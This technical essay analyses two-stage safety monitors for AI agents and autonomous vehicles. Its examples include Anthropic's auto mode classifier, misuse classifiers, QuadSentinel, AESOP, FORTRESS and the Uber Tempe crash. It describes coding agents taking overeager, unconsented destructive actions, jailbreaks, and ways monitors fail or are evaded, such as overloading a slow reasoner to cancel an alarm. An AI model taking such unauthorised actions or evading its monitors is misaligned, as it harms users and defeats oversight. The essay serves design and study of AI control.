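Suppose that one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the invented example, and that the dangerous ones resemble the 52. About one block in 92 would be justified with stage 1 alone, and about one in 6 with both stages. Stage 2 would spare users about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it let through. Someone who would put up with 780 interruptions to prevent one unauthorised deletion should therefore prefer stage 1 alone, provided they would leave it switched on.

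The fact that a fast "safe" verdict is final matters less here than the algebra suggests, because stage 1 accounts for only 6.6 points of the 17% miss rate. Stage 2 adds the other 10.4 by clearing actions that stage 1 had correctly flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different prompts, but none did more good than harm. Written reasoning may make this mistake easier, since the model can reason its way from a loosely related remark to permission.

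Two later changes reduce the problem without adding more reasoning. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. It also receives more context, such as whether an upload's destination is public. Anthropic made most of the context changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without a false positive rate for the revised version, it's hard to tell how much of that gain came from better judgement and how much from blocking more actions.

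Some actions never reach stage 1, either because the tool is exempt or because the user has written a rule that always allows the command. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 5% of users of the command-line version allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programming-language interpreters that allowed nearly as much. Auto mode suspends such broad rules because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

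### A blocking check and a cheap denial

Confirmation is safe in auto mode because the command can't run until every stage that has to examine it has finished. A slow verdict makes the user wait, but it can't arrive after the deletion. If the action were already under way, requiring confirmation would let the harm continue until the slow reasoner finished.

A single false alarm doesn't end the session. Anthropic calls this "deny and continue". The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. If there is no user interface, it ends the process.

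The limits would be impractical without stage 2. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Even 0.4% would be too high if each false alarm ended the session, because the chance of at least one over 200 harmless checked actions is about 55%, assuming independent errors. False denials probably cluster, though, because an agent that retries a misjudged action tends to try something similar. The limit of 3 in a row may therefore matter more than it would with independent errors.

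### The comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and published a comparison with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

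The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the claim that frequent interruptions lose their effect, though 17% is already low, and a different mix of testers may have seen the later commands.

Auto mode and the testers both stopped 137 of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked another 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. If each of auto mode's blocks had needed a tester's agreement, the system would have stopped 137 dangerous commands instead of 937. People would presumably pay more attention to an explicit alarm than to a routine prompt, so this overstates the loss. But it still shows how much a confirmation rule depends on whoever confirms the alarm.

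Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The inserted commands were "clearly dangerous", so they were easier to catch than the 52 borderline overeager actions, which may explain why auto mode did better here. The study didn't test stage 1 on its own, so it shows that auto mode beats tired human reviewers, but not that confirmation beats an immediate block. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for such review on high-stakes infrastructure.

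### Two-stage filters in other systems

OpenAI uses a confirmation rule to guard against misuse of its models, and the fast stage applies a much broader test than the slow one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a topical classifier that determines only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the content falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. Nearly all content about biological weapons is also about biology, so the fast stage can catch most of it without assessing danger.

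OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing it found 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning monitor found 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. Multiplying the two detection rates to get a combined rate of about 80% would mean little, because the first test used examples resembling ordinary traffic and the second used borderline cases and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version.

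The newer design in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers cybersecurity and has more than one kind of fast classifier. Some classify the topic, and others look for patterns in the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the reasoning model, which can block the response. The first stage of this confirmation rule is therefore an OR rule, which raises the maximum share of hazards the whole system can detect. Two independent fast monitors that each catch 90% of hazards would together send 99% to the reasoning model.

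At Anthropic, a similar system guards chat models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a single classifier, which reads each response together with the request, with a two-stage design. In the two-stage design, a small model screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to a newer version of the classifier, which is about three times as large. The two designs refused nearly the same share of production traffic (0.036% for the two-stage design and 0.038% for the single classifier), and paid attackers found serious weaknesses in them at nearly the same rate. The two-stage design cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4, although the newer classifier accounts for a factor of 3 by itself. Adding the small model therefore mainly saved money compared with running the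 slower classifier on everything.

In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's activations that costs almost nothing to compute. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage thus cleared about 99% of what it received. The rule isn't a pure AND, however, because the probe's score still counts after escalation:

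final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

When the two scores are combined, a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards "safe". Under a strict confirmation rule, the probe score has no influence once the classifier has answered. Keeping the probe score in the decision makes sense if the probe detects something the classifier misses, and Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two gave better protection than either alone. In about 1,736 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

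*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a guard for software agents with and without a second review. The guard translates written policies into logical rules and checks every message and action of a group of agents against them. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rules first. Its approvals are final, but the larger GPT-4o reviews its denials. On AgentHarm, a version with a single referee blocked every harmful task but also 34.1% of the harmless ones. The full system blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones. These percentages fit a test with 88 tasks of each kind, in which case the review removed 28 of 30 false blocks and 13 of 88 correct ones.

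The next table shows the effect of the second stage, assuming the single referee flags the same tasks as the full system's first stage.

| | Harmless cases, flagged → blocked | Harmful cases, flagged → blocked | False flags kept by stage 2 | True flags kept by stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 5% → 0.05% | 90% → 85.5% | 1% | 95% |
| Auto mode (overeager actions) | 8.5% → 0.4% | 93.4% → 83% | 5% | 89% |
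| QuadSentinel (AgentHarm) | 34.1% → 2.3% | 100% → 85.2% | 7% | 85% |

The two real systems are surprisingly similar, given how different their first stages are. Both second stages perform worse than the one in the example, as expected, because harmless actions that set off a fast filter tend to look more suspicious than harmless actions in general. If the example's slow reasoner kept the same shares of true and false flags as auto mode's second stage, about 25% of the stops would be justified instead of 63%.

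In QuadSentinel's test, 97.4% of blocks were correct, but half of the tasks were harmful, which makes the blocks look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 were harmful and QuadSentinel blocked the same shares of harmful and harmless tasks, only 3.6% of its blocks would be correct, with about 27 needless blocks for every justified one. An agent can work under those conditions only if it can recover from a block. Yang and colleagues return the reason for each denial to the agent, which can then correct the action, for example by removing a secret key from a message before resending it.

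## The view that a fast alarm should only pause the system

Waiting for confirmation does little harm in Claude Code because the command hasn't run yet. A drone descending towards a landing pad is already moving, and if it continues for the ten seconds that a slow reasoner needs, it may land before the verdict arrives. Under the hold rule, the drone would instead pause, for example by hovering, until the slow reasoner returns a verdict.

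The case for this rule is that it matches each monitor's authority to its strengths. The fast monitor responds early but is often wrong, so its alarm controls only the next few seconds, and the slower, more accurate reasoner makes the lasting decision. A false alarm then causes a short pause instead of an aborted task, and a real hazard can do damage for 0.1 seconds instead of 10.

The table compares the rules on a million actions from the invented example. The assumptions are that the slow reasoner examines only flagged actions under the confirmation and hold rules, and that actions run during its review unless something stops them.

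| Rule | Hazards interrupted after 0.1 s | Hazards stopped for good | Harmless actions stopped for good | Harmless actions paused, then released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 900 | 995 | 59,440 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0 | 855 | 500 | 0 |
| Hold | 900 | 855 | 500 | 49,450 |

Holding and confirming have the same final error rates and differ only in what happens before the slow verdict. Of the 900 hazards that the hold rule interrupts, the slow reasoner wrongly clears 45, which the system then releases. In those cases the hold only postpones the harm, unless the hazard has gone away in the meantime, as when a pedestrian leaves the road. If the slow reasoner examined every action and the system followed its verdicts, the final true and false positive rates would be 0.95 and 0.01. But the 95 extra hazards caught this way would run for ten seconds first, and the slow reasoner would still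 wrongly clear the same 45.

Pausing at a fast alarm prevents 855 hazards but interrupts 49,950 harmless actions. If we ignore the 500 interruptions that end in a needless stop, pausing is worthwhile when a hazard does more than about 58 times as much damage as a ten-second pause. For stopping at a fast alarm, the threshold was 55 times the damage of a needless stop, which is usually much higher.

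The time lost to false alarms also depends on how often the monitor runs. A coding agent that runs one command a minute would lose half a second per command on average, too little to notice. A control loop that checks ten observations a second, with the same 5% false positive rate and independent errors, would get a false alarm about every 2 seconds of running time. Each hold lasts 9.9 seconds, so the system would be on hold about 83% of the time. Successive observations resemble each other, so false alarms would cluster and the real share would be lower. Still, to keep holds below 1% of the time, the fast monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,000 verdicts.

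### The Simplex architecture

The idea of handing control to something safer while a complex component is in doubt comes from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, trusted one takes over when the complex one's commands become risky. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

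Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and hard to verify. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, so nobody has to prove that the complex controller is always right.

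The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo compares switching at the edge of the safe states to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers therefore work with a smaller set, the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of states from which the simple controller can guarantee that all future states are also in the set.

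*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) states the switching condition for a proposed command. Let η be the control period, the time until the next chance to intervene. The simple controller must take over if the command could

- lead to an unsafe state at any point during the next η seconds, or
- leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of them.

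A system that starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule stays safe, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

The control period makes a large difference. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at v = 10 metres per second and can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared. If it keeps its speed until the next chance to intervene, it has to start braking while its distance from the wall is still at least

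vη + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a braking distance of 10 metres needs 11 metres to stop if its monitor can intervene every 0.1 seconds, but 110 metres if the monitor needs 10 seconds. If the car relied on the slow reasoner to start braking, it would have to treat every obstacle within 110 metres as an emergency, so the fast monitor needs the power to pre-empt the reasoner.

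In practice, the guarantee depends on how well engineers can identify recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that precomputed checks require little computation at runtime but become conservative when the mathematical certificates behind them are restrictive. The simple controller then takes over unnecessarily.

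Simplex also works with hazards that software can calculate from quantities such as position and speed. There is no proof that a detector trained to recognise unusual scenes will raise an alarm in time. If such a detector controls the switch, the fallback can still be proven, but the system is no longer guaranteed to use it.

### Switching back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the simple controller stays in charge forever once it has taken over. The takeover is therefore a permanent stop with a good fallback. A pause also needs a condition for switching back, and Phan and colleagues found relatively little work on this.

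At a minimum, the simple controller must be able to take over again from the system's current state if the complex one misbehaves. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a dwell time, a minimum period during which the simple controller stays in control so that the system can settle. Without it, control may keep switching between the two, which can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

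Switching back is less urgent than taking over. While the simple controller keeps the system safe, ten seconds of deliberation only reduce performance, so a slow reasoner can reasonably decide when to switch back. But unlike Sha's Simplex design, which relies on the simple component because engineers can verify it, the hold rule lets a large, unverified model lift the restriction.

### AESOP

The most complete hold rule for a robot with a language model is AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues presented in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). They designed it for hazards such as burning debris on a drone's landing pad. An ordinary flight controller misses such hazards because it accounts for only the drone's motion and the obstacles it has to avoid.

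The fast monitor compares the current scene with the robot's past experience. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text, and an embedding model turns the text into a vector e. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If e₁ to e_N are the vectors of N scenes from normal operation, the simplest anomaly score is

s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), taken over all i.

The score is high when no past scene closely resembles the current one. In most tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest scenes instead of one. They scored each normal scene against all the others, so that it wouldn't match itself, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. About 5% of these scenes therefore score above the threshold, but this rate isn't guaranteed for new normal scenes.

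The object detector and a small embedding model together take about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone. In a text-based test with an air taxi, this fast monitor distinguished normal from anomalous scenes with an accuracy of 0.93, while GPT-4 with written reasoning reached 0.86. The fast monitor had an advantage because it had access to the stored scenes, while GPT-4 had to infer what the aircraft normally encounters.

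But a new scene isn't necessarily dangerous. Sinha and colleagues also tested, in a driving simulator, a version that embeds camera images directly. When they removed the test routes from its stored experience, its false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. A text-based version with a larger embedding model reached 19% under the same conditions, even with perfect object descriptions. A car that paused at each of these alarms would make little progress on an unfamiliar road.

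After an alarm, a language model receives the scene description and either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects one of several interventions. Each intervention has a recovery region, such as a grassy field, where the drone can stay indefinitely.

The planner has to keep these regions within reach while the language model works. At every time step it computes an ordinary trajectory towards the goal and a recovery trajectory to each available region, all T steps long. K is the largest number of steps that the language model may take. If uⁱ(t) is the control input at step t on recovery trajectory i, and u⁰(t) the input on the ordinary one, the planner imposes two constraints:

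uⁱ(t) = u⁰(t) for every i,

uⁱ(t), …, uⁱ(t+K) = uʲ(t), …, uʲ(t+K) for every i and j.

The first ensures that the drone's next move is compatible with every recovery trajectory. The second makes the recovery trajectories identical for K steps before they branch. If the drone flew towards the field while it waited, the parking lot might be out of reach by the time the language model chose it. In simulation, planning this way made the drone descend and slow down after an alarm, so it keeps flying cautiously during the hold rather than stopping.

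### What Algorithm 1 checks and what Theorem 1 guarantees

Algorithm 1, the control loop, does one of three things at each time step:

1. If there has been no alarm, or the language model has judged the last one harmless, it picks a set of reachable regions, computes the trajectories and runs the fast monitor. An alarm starts the language model.
2. If the language model is still working, it keeps the regions chosen at the time of the alarm and recomputes the trajectories. It shortens both K and T by the number of steps since the alarm.
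3. If the language model has chosen an intervention, it steers the drone to that region.

The fast monitor does not run while the language model is considering an alarm. A second hazard that appears during that time goes undetected, because the language model is working from the scene at the time of the alarm. If it judges that scene harmless, the fast monitor resumes at once and can still catch the second hazard. If it chooses an intervention, the fast monitor never runs again, even if something blocks the field before the vehicle reaches it. Running the monitor throughout would take little computing time, but a second alarm would require a second verdict from the language model, and the planner has reserved time for only one.

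A harmless anomaly that stays in view causes the opposite problem. Taken literally, Algorithm 1 releases the drone, runs the fast monitor on the same object and starts another hold. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the fast monitor could learn from the language model's verdicts, so that it doesn't trigger the model twice for the same harmless anomaly, but they leave this to future work.

By Theorem 1, if the planner finds a solution at the start, the drone always respects the limits on its state and controls and can always reach at least one recovery region. If the language model chooses an intervention, the drone is in the corresponding region T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

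The proof relies on reusing old plans. After the drone flies the first step of a valid plan, the rest is still valid. During ordinary flight, the planner can add one more step at the end, because a drone in a recovery region can always remain there. While the language model is working, the planner adds no steps, so the plans get shorter.

The theorem assumes that the drone moves as its mathematical model predicts and that the language model answers within K steps. The first assumption was only roughly true in the trials with a real drone, which made a small jump before landing on its alternative pad. Sinha and colleagues attribute the jump to a blind spot in the tracking system and to the extra lift near a surface, which the mathematical model left out.

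The theorem doesn't cover whether either monitor's judgement is correct. If the fast monitor fails to detect the fire on the landing pad, or the language model classifies it as harmless, the drone can land in the flames without breaking any of the limits.

### Recovery rates and the time for an answer

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the region the language model chose in 100% of them. A planner that kept recovery trajectories ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that planned a recovery only after the language model answered succeeded in 15%. In one example, the planner that ignored the delay had routes to two grassy fields when the alarm came. By the time the language model chose a field, the planner had switched to regions further along, and the drone crash-landed.

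These rates measure how often the drone reached the chosen region, not whether that region was the right choice. Theorem 1 predicts 100% if its assumptions hold, so the result mainly confirms that the planner works when answers arrive on time. Both baselines flew on as normal until the answer arrived, rather than stopping to hover. The experiment is therefore good evidence for holding, but it doesn't show that a drone needs a more elaborate method than hovering.

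The language model also makes errors. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for an intervention in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Even with perfect detection and perfect flying, a drone that relied on it would resume its task in 11% of the dangerous cases.

That version of GPT-4 was also much too slow for the simulated drone. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, based on another group's measurements of GPT-4 in a conversational setting. Sinha and colleagues themselves measured an average of 18.88 seconds with written reasoning, nearly five times the simulated planner's 4-second horizon. So no single working system achieved both the 100% recovery rate and the 0.89 true positive rate.

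The trials with a real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.10 seconds on average, with K set to 4.3 seconds and a 10-second horizon. On the air-taxi anomalies, this model called for an intervention in 82% of the dangerous cases and 28% of the harmless ones. The drone behaved as intended in the staged situations. It diverted when another drone was on its pad, withdrew to a holding zone when the alternative pad was also occupied, and slowed down for an unfamiliar keyboard before continuing. This shows the design can work on real hardware, but a few staged situations can't establish a success rate.

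The 4.3-second figure is the 95th percentile across 500 test queries, so about one answer in 20 would arrive later. Theorem 1 requires every answer to be on time. None was late in the trials, but over 20 alarms the chance of at least one late answer would be about 64% if delays are independent.

Newer models still have this problem. By the same method, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the faster of the two timed reasoning models in the driving study, would need a K of about 12 seconds. A larger K also restricts the drone when nothing is wrong, because the planner applies both constraints throughout the flight. The drone may fly only where its recovery trajectories could stay together for another K steps.

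### Preparing the fallback in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that avoids the wait by using the slow models during normal operation. It stores their answers and loads them after an alarm. The times below are averages from tests with a real drone.

| Step | When | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
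| A vision-language model marks possible landing points, such as empty roofs | before an alarm | 5.8 s |
| A reasoning model lists possible failures, such as "near human" or "high temperature" | before an alarm | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| The system calibrates a threshold for each failure | before an alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
| The system checks places against the list | after an alarm | 0.011 s |
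| The planner finds a route | after an alarm | 1.28 s |

The check uses embeddings, as in AESOP, but compares a place with named failures instead of past scenes. Let d(x, φ) be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the description of place x and the name of failure φ. The system sets a threshold Δ for each failure so that nearly all descriptions known to be safe are at least that far away. A place counts as dangerous if

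Δ − d(x, φ) > 0

for any failure on the list. On a construction site, a walking robot with this check accepted a person and a ladder separately but linked a person on a ladder to "worker injury", although its calibration data contained no similar failure. The planner then looks for a route that avoids all dangerous places. If it finds none to one landing point, it tries another.

Ganai and colleagues compared the check with reasoning models that judged each description on the spot. On data from the walking robot, the best embedding model flagged 82% of the dangerous descriptions and accepted 98% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged all the dangerous ones but accepted only 70% of the safe ones. The embedding model has the higher average of the two rates (0.90 against 0.85), but a designer who worries most about misses would prefer o4-mini if there were time to run it. The choice of embedding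 model also matters a lot. Voyage AI's model averaged 0.97 on descriptions for an autonomous boat but only 0.73 on the walking robot's data, where the best model averaged 0.90.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe landing plans in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner adapted from AESOP avoided collisions but flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. This comparison tests the map of dangerous places, not AESOP's holds, because both planners started after the alarm and received the same landing points.

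FORTRESS flies to a fallback after a monitor's alarm without checking whether the alarm was justified, so a false alarm causes an unnecessary diversion. By itself, it's closer to the OR rule than to a hold. But a fallback site such as a roof is also a good place to wait, and Ganai and colleagues mention waiting for a danger to subside, or for human help, among the purposes of a fallback. A system could combine the two designs by flying to a prepared landing point after an alarm and letting a slow reasoner decide there whether to resume. The reasoner would then no longer have to answer within K steps.

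A stored landing point may no longer be suitable when the drone needs it. In simulation, FORTRESS addresses this by rerunning its object detectors along the way and replanning at least every 15 steps. It can't yet use moving fallback goals, such as a gap in traffic that a car could merge into, and it doesn't handle failures already under way. The 1.28 seconds of planning would also be long for a car, which travels about 18 metres in that time at 50 km/h.

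### Systems with nowhere to wait

Pausing works only if the system can reach a safe state in time and stay there until the slower model gives its verdict. A software agent usually has such a state before it runs a command, but may not have one halfway through changing a database. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

Aeroplanes can't stop in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. If the fast monitor is right, the aircraft has to do this at once, and a slow reasoner could only help decide what happens afterwards.

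Another approach in the same paper is to keep a recently computed safe trajectory ready that the system can switch to at any time. For a car, this might be a slow drive to the hard shoulder. The slow reasoner can cancel the manoeuvre partway through, so the car gains some time without having to stop. If no safe trajectory exists, both the fallback and the planned action are risky, and the hold rule can't determine which to choose.

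### What to do when the slow verdict doesn't arrive

Sha's paper contains a simple model for handling timeouts. The designers of a program that sorts lists have a fast sorting routine that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They give the fast routine a time limit and check its output. Missing the limit counts as a failure, just as a wrongly sorted list does, and in either case the verified routine sorts the list instead.

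The equivalent for a hold is to move to the fallback when the time limit expires. Algorithm 1 has no such step. After K steps without an answer, the stretch that the recovery trajectories must share would have a negative length, which is meaningless. Sinha and colleagues mention choosing a fallback automatically after a timeout as future work.

Suppose that 5% of the slow verdicts in the invented example miss the time limit, whether or not the action is hazardous. Per million actions, this leaves 45 hazards and about 2,500 harmless actions with a fast alarm and no slow verdict. If the system releases them all, the 45 hazards go ahead. If it stops them all, the total number of needless stops rises from 500 to nearly 3,000. Among these actions, there are again about 55 needless stops for each hazard stopped, because the system has only the fast verdict to use.

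There are two good reasons not to release a paused system when the slower model times out, although a designer who wouldn't stop the system on a fast alarm alone might prefer to. Difficult cases probably take longer to reason about, so the cases that time out may be hazardous more often than average. An attacker can also cancel an alarm by overloading the slower model or giving it something long to think about. The second reason matters most for software agents, which often read text that an attacker has written.

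A longer time limit reduces needless stops. If only 1% of verdicts were late, there would be about 1,000 needless stops. The maximum limit depends on the fallback, because the system has to switch to it while it still can. A hovering drone can wait until its battery has just enough charge to land safely. An agent can hold a command that hasn't run for much longer, and can ask a person in the meantime. If the slow reasoner usually needs more time than the fallback allows, most holds will end in a stop anyway, and the designer might as well use the OR rule.

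## The view that priority should depend on the cost of waiting

Suppose a coding agent is about to edit a file under version control, and a car is approaching something that may be a person. In both cases the fast monitor raises an alarm and the slow reasoner needs another ten seconds. The agent can carry on, because the user can undo a bad edit in a minute, but the car has to brake now. A rule that always stops at a fast alarm would interrupt the edit needlessly, while always waiting for confirmation could let the car hit someone. The hold rule handles the two cases better, but it still pauses for every trivial edit, and braking hard on a busy road is much riskier than hovering.

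No fixed priority between the two monitors suits both cases. Under the cost-of-waiting rule, the system responds to each alarm by choosing the option with the smaller expected loss.

### Comparing expected losses

Let p be the probability that a fast alarm is real, H the harm that a hold would avert, and C the cost of a needless hold. If the system continues, it loses H when the alarm is real, so its expected loss is pH. If it holds, it loses C when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. It should therefore hold if

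p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently H/C > (1 − p)/p.

In the invented example, p is about 0.0177 after a fast alarm, which gives the familiar threshold of about 55. After a fast verdict of "safe", p is about 1 in 9,500, so the harm must be about 9,500 times the cost of waiting to reach the threshold.

H covers only harm that would occur before the slow verdict arrives, because the slow reasoner can still prevent the rest. If a memory leak is going to crash a server in an hour, waiting ten seconds does almost no harm, however bad the crash would be. The next table applies the rule to three commands that take effect immediately. It measures losses in working time, and the figures are again invented.

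| Command | Harm if the hazard is real | Harm ÷ cost of a 10-second hold | After a fast alarm | After a fast "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file under version control | 1 minute | 6 | continue | continue |
| Overwrite a day's unsaved work | 8 hours | 2,880 | hold | continue |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 1,000 hours | 360,000 | hold | hold |

In the last row, the system waits for the slow reasoner before starting the deletion, even though the fast monitor has found nothing wrong. The cost-of-waiting rule makes the slow check blocking for actions like this one. The OR, confirmation and hold rules would all let the deletion start without waiting.

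The derivation assumes that the designer knows p, which depends heavily on how common hazards are. If they occur in 1 of 10,000 actions instead of 1 in 1,000, the threshold after a fast alarm rises from 55 to about 555. Rates that low are hard to measure. The derivation also assumes that a hold averts the whole harm. If it averts only a tenth, the threshold also rises tenfold. The threshold was 58 rather than 55 in the comparison of the hold rule with the others because the slow reasoner there wrongly released 5% of the hazards.

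### How false alarms add up

The formula considers one alarm at a time, but a monitor checks the same system over and over. If each check has a false positive rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor raises a false alarm in 0.5% of checks and errors are independent, a run with 200 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one check in 3,900. If errors clustered, they would affect fewer runs, but each affected run would contain several false alarms.

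If every alarm ended the run, 63% of harmless runs would fail. This matters much less where an alarm disrupts the run as little as a denial does in Claude Code's auto mode.

The expected-loss rule can handle repeated alarms as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses from each alarm. This no longer holds if one more alarm leads the user to switch the monitor off, so a designer who counts only the ten seconds of delay sets C too low. But setting C too high can suppress alarms that matter.

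### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and a human operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the recorded data.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
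| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | about 44 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The system predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
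| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, with the car travelling at 19 metres per second, the system verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, although the system did not alert her to do so. The delay was in effect a confirmation rule with a one-second limit. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

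The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to false alarms, but they show that braking hard without need may cause a crash.

After the one-second delay, Uber's system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It couldn't, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

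The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car covered about 22 metres between the alarm and the impact. Tempe police judged that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have just avoided the crash, or led to a slow impact if the brakes took a moment to respond. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up. Under that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, so the limit mattered at least as much as the one-second wait.

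The alarm also came late, 4.4 seconds after the first detection. The system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was off at the time. The Los Angeles Times (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, wrote that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" and that Uber had also disabled the factory system. The NTSB's final report gives reasons other than false alarms for disabling the factory system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module couldn't assign priority if both systems sent it a braking command.

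Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

When Uber resumed testing, it had removed the suppression, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cars now drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A needless stop is also less dangerous under those conditions. The factory braking stayed on, and Uber worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the two systems. The NTSB says that which system has priority "depends on the circumstances", but doesn't specify them.

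### Deciding when to call the slow model

Two papers from October 2026 examine when a fast model should call a slow one. Their fast models choose actions instead of monitoring them, but the decision has the same form, because a call costs time and pays off only if the fast model was about to go wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, considers robots in which a fast control model acts at every step and a slower model occasionally corrects it. The value of a call is

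(probability that the fast model is failing) × (average improvement from a correction if it is),

and the robot should call the slow model whenever this exceeds the cost of the call.

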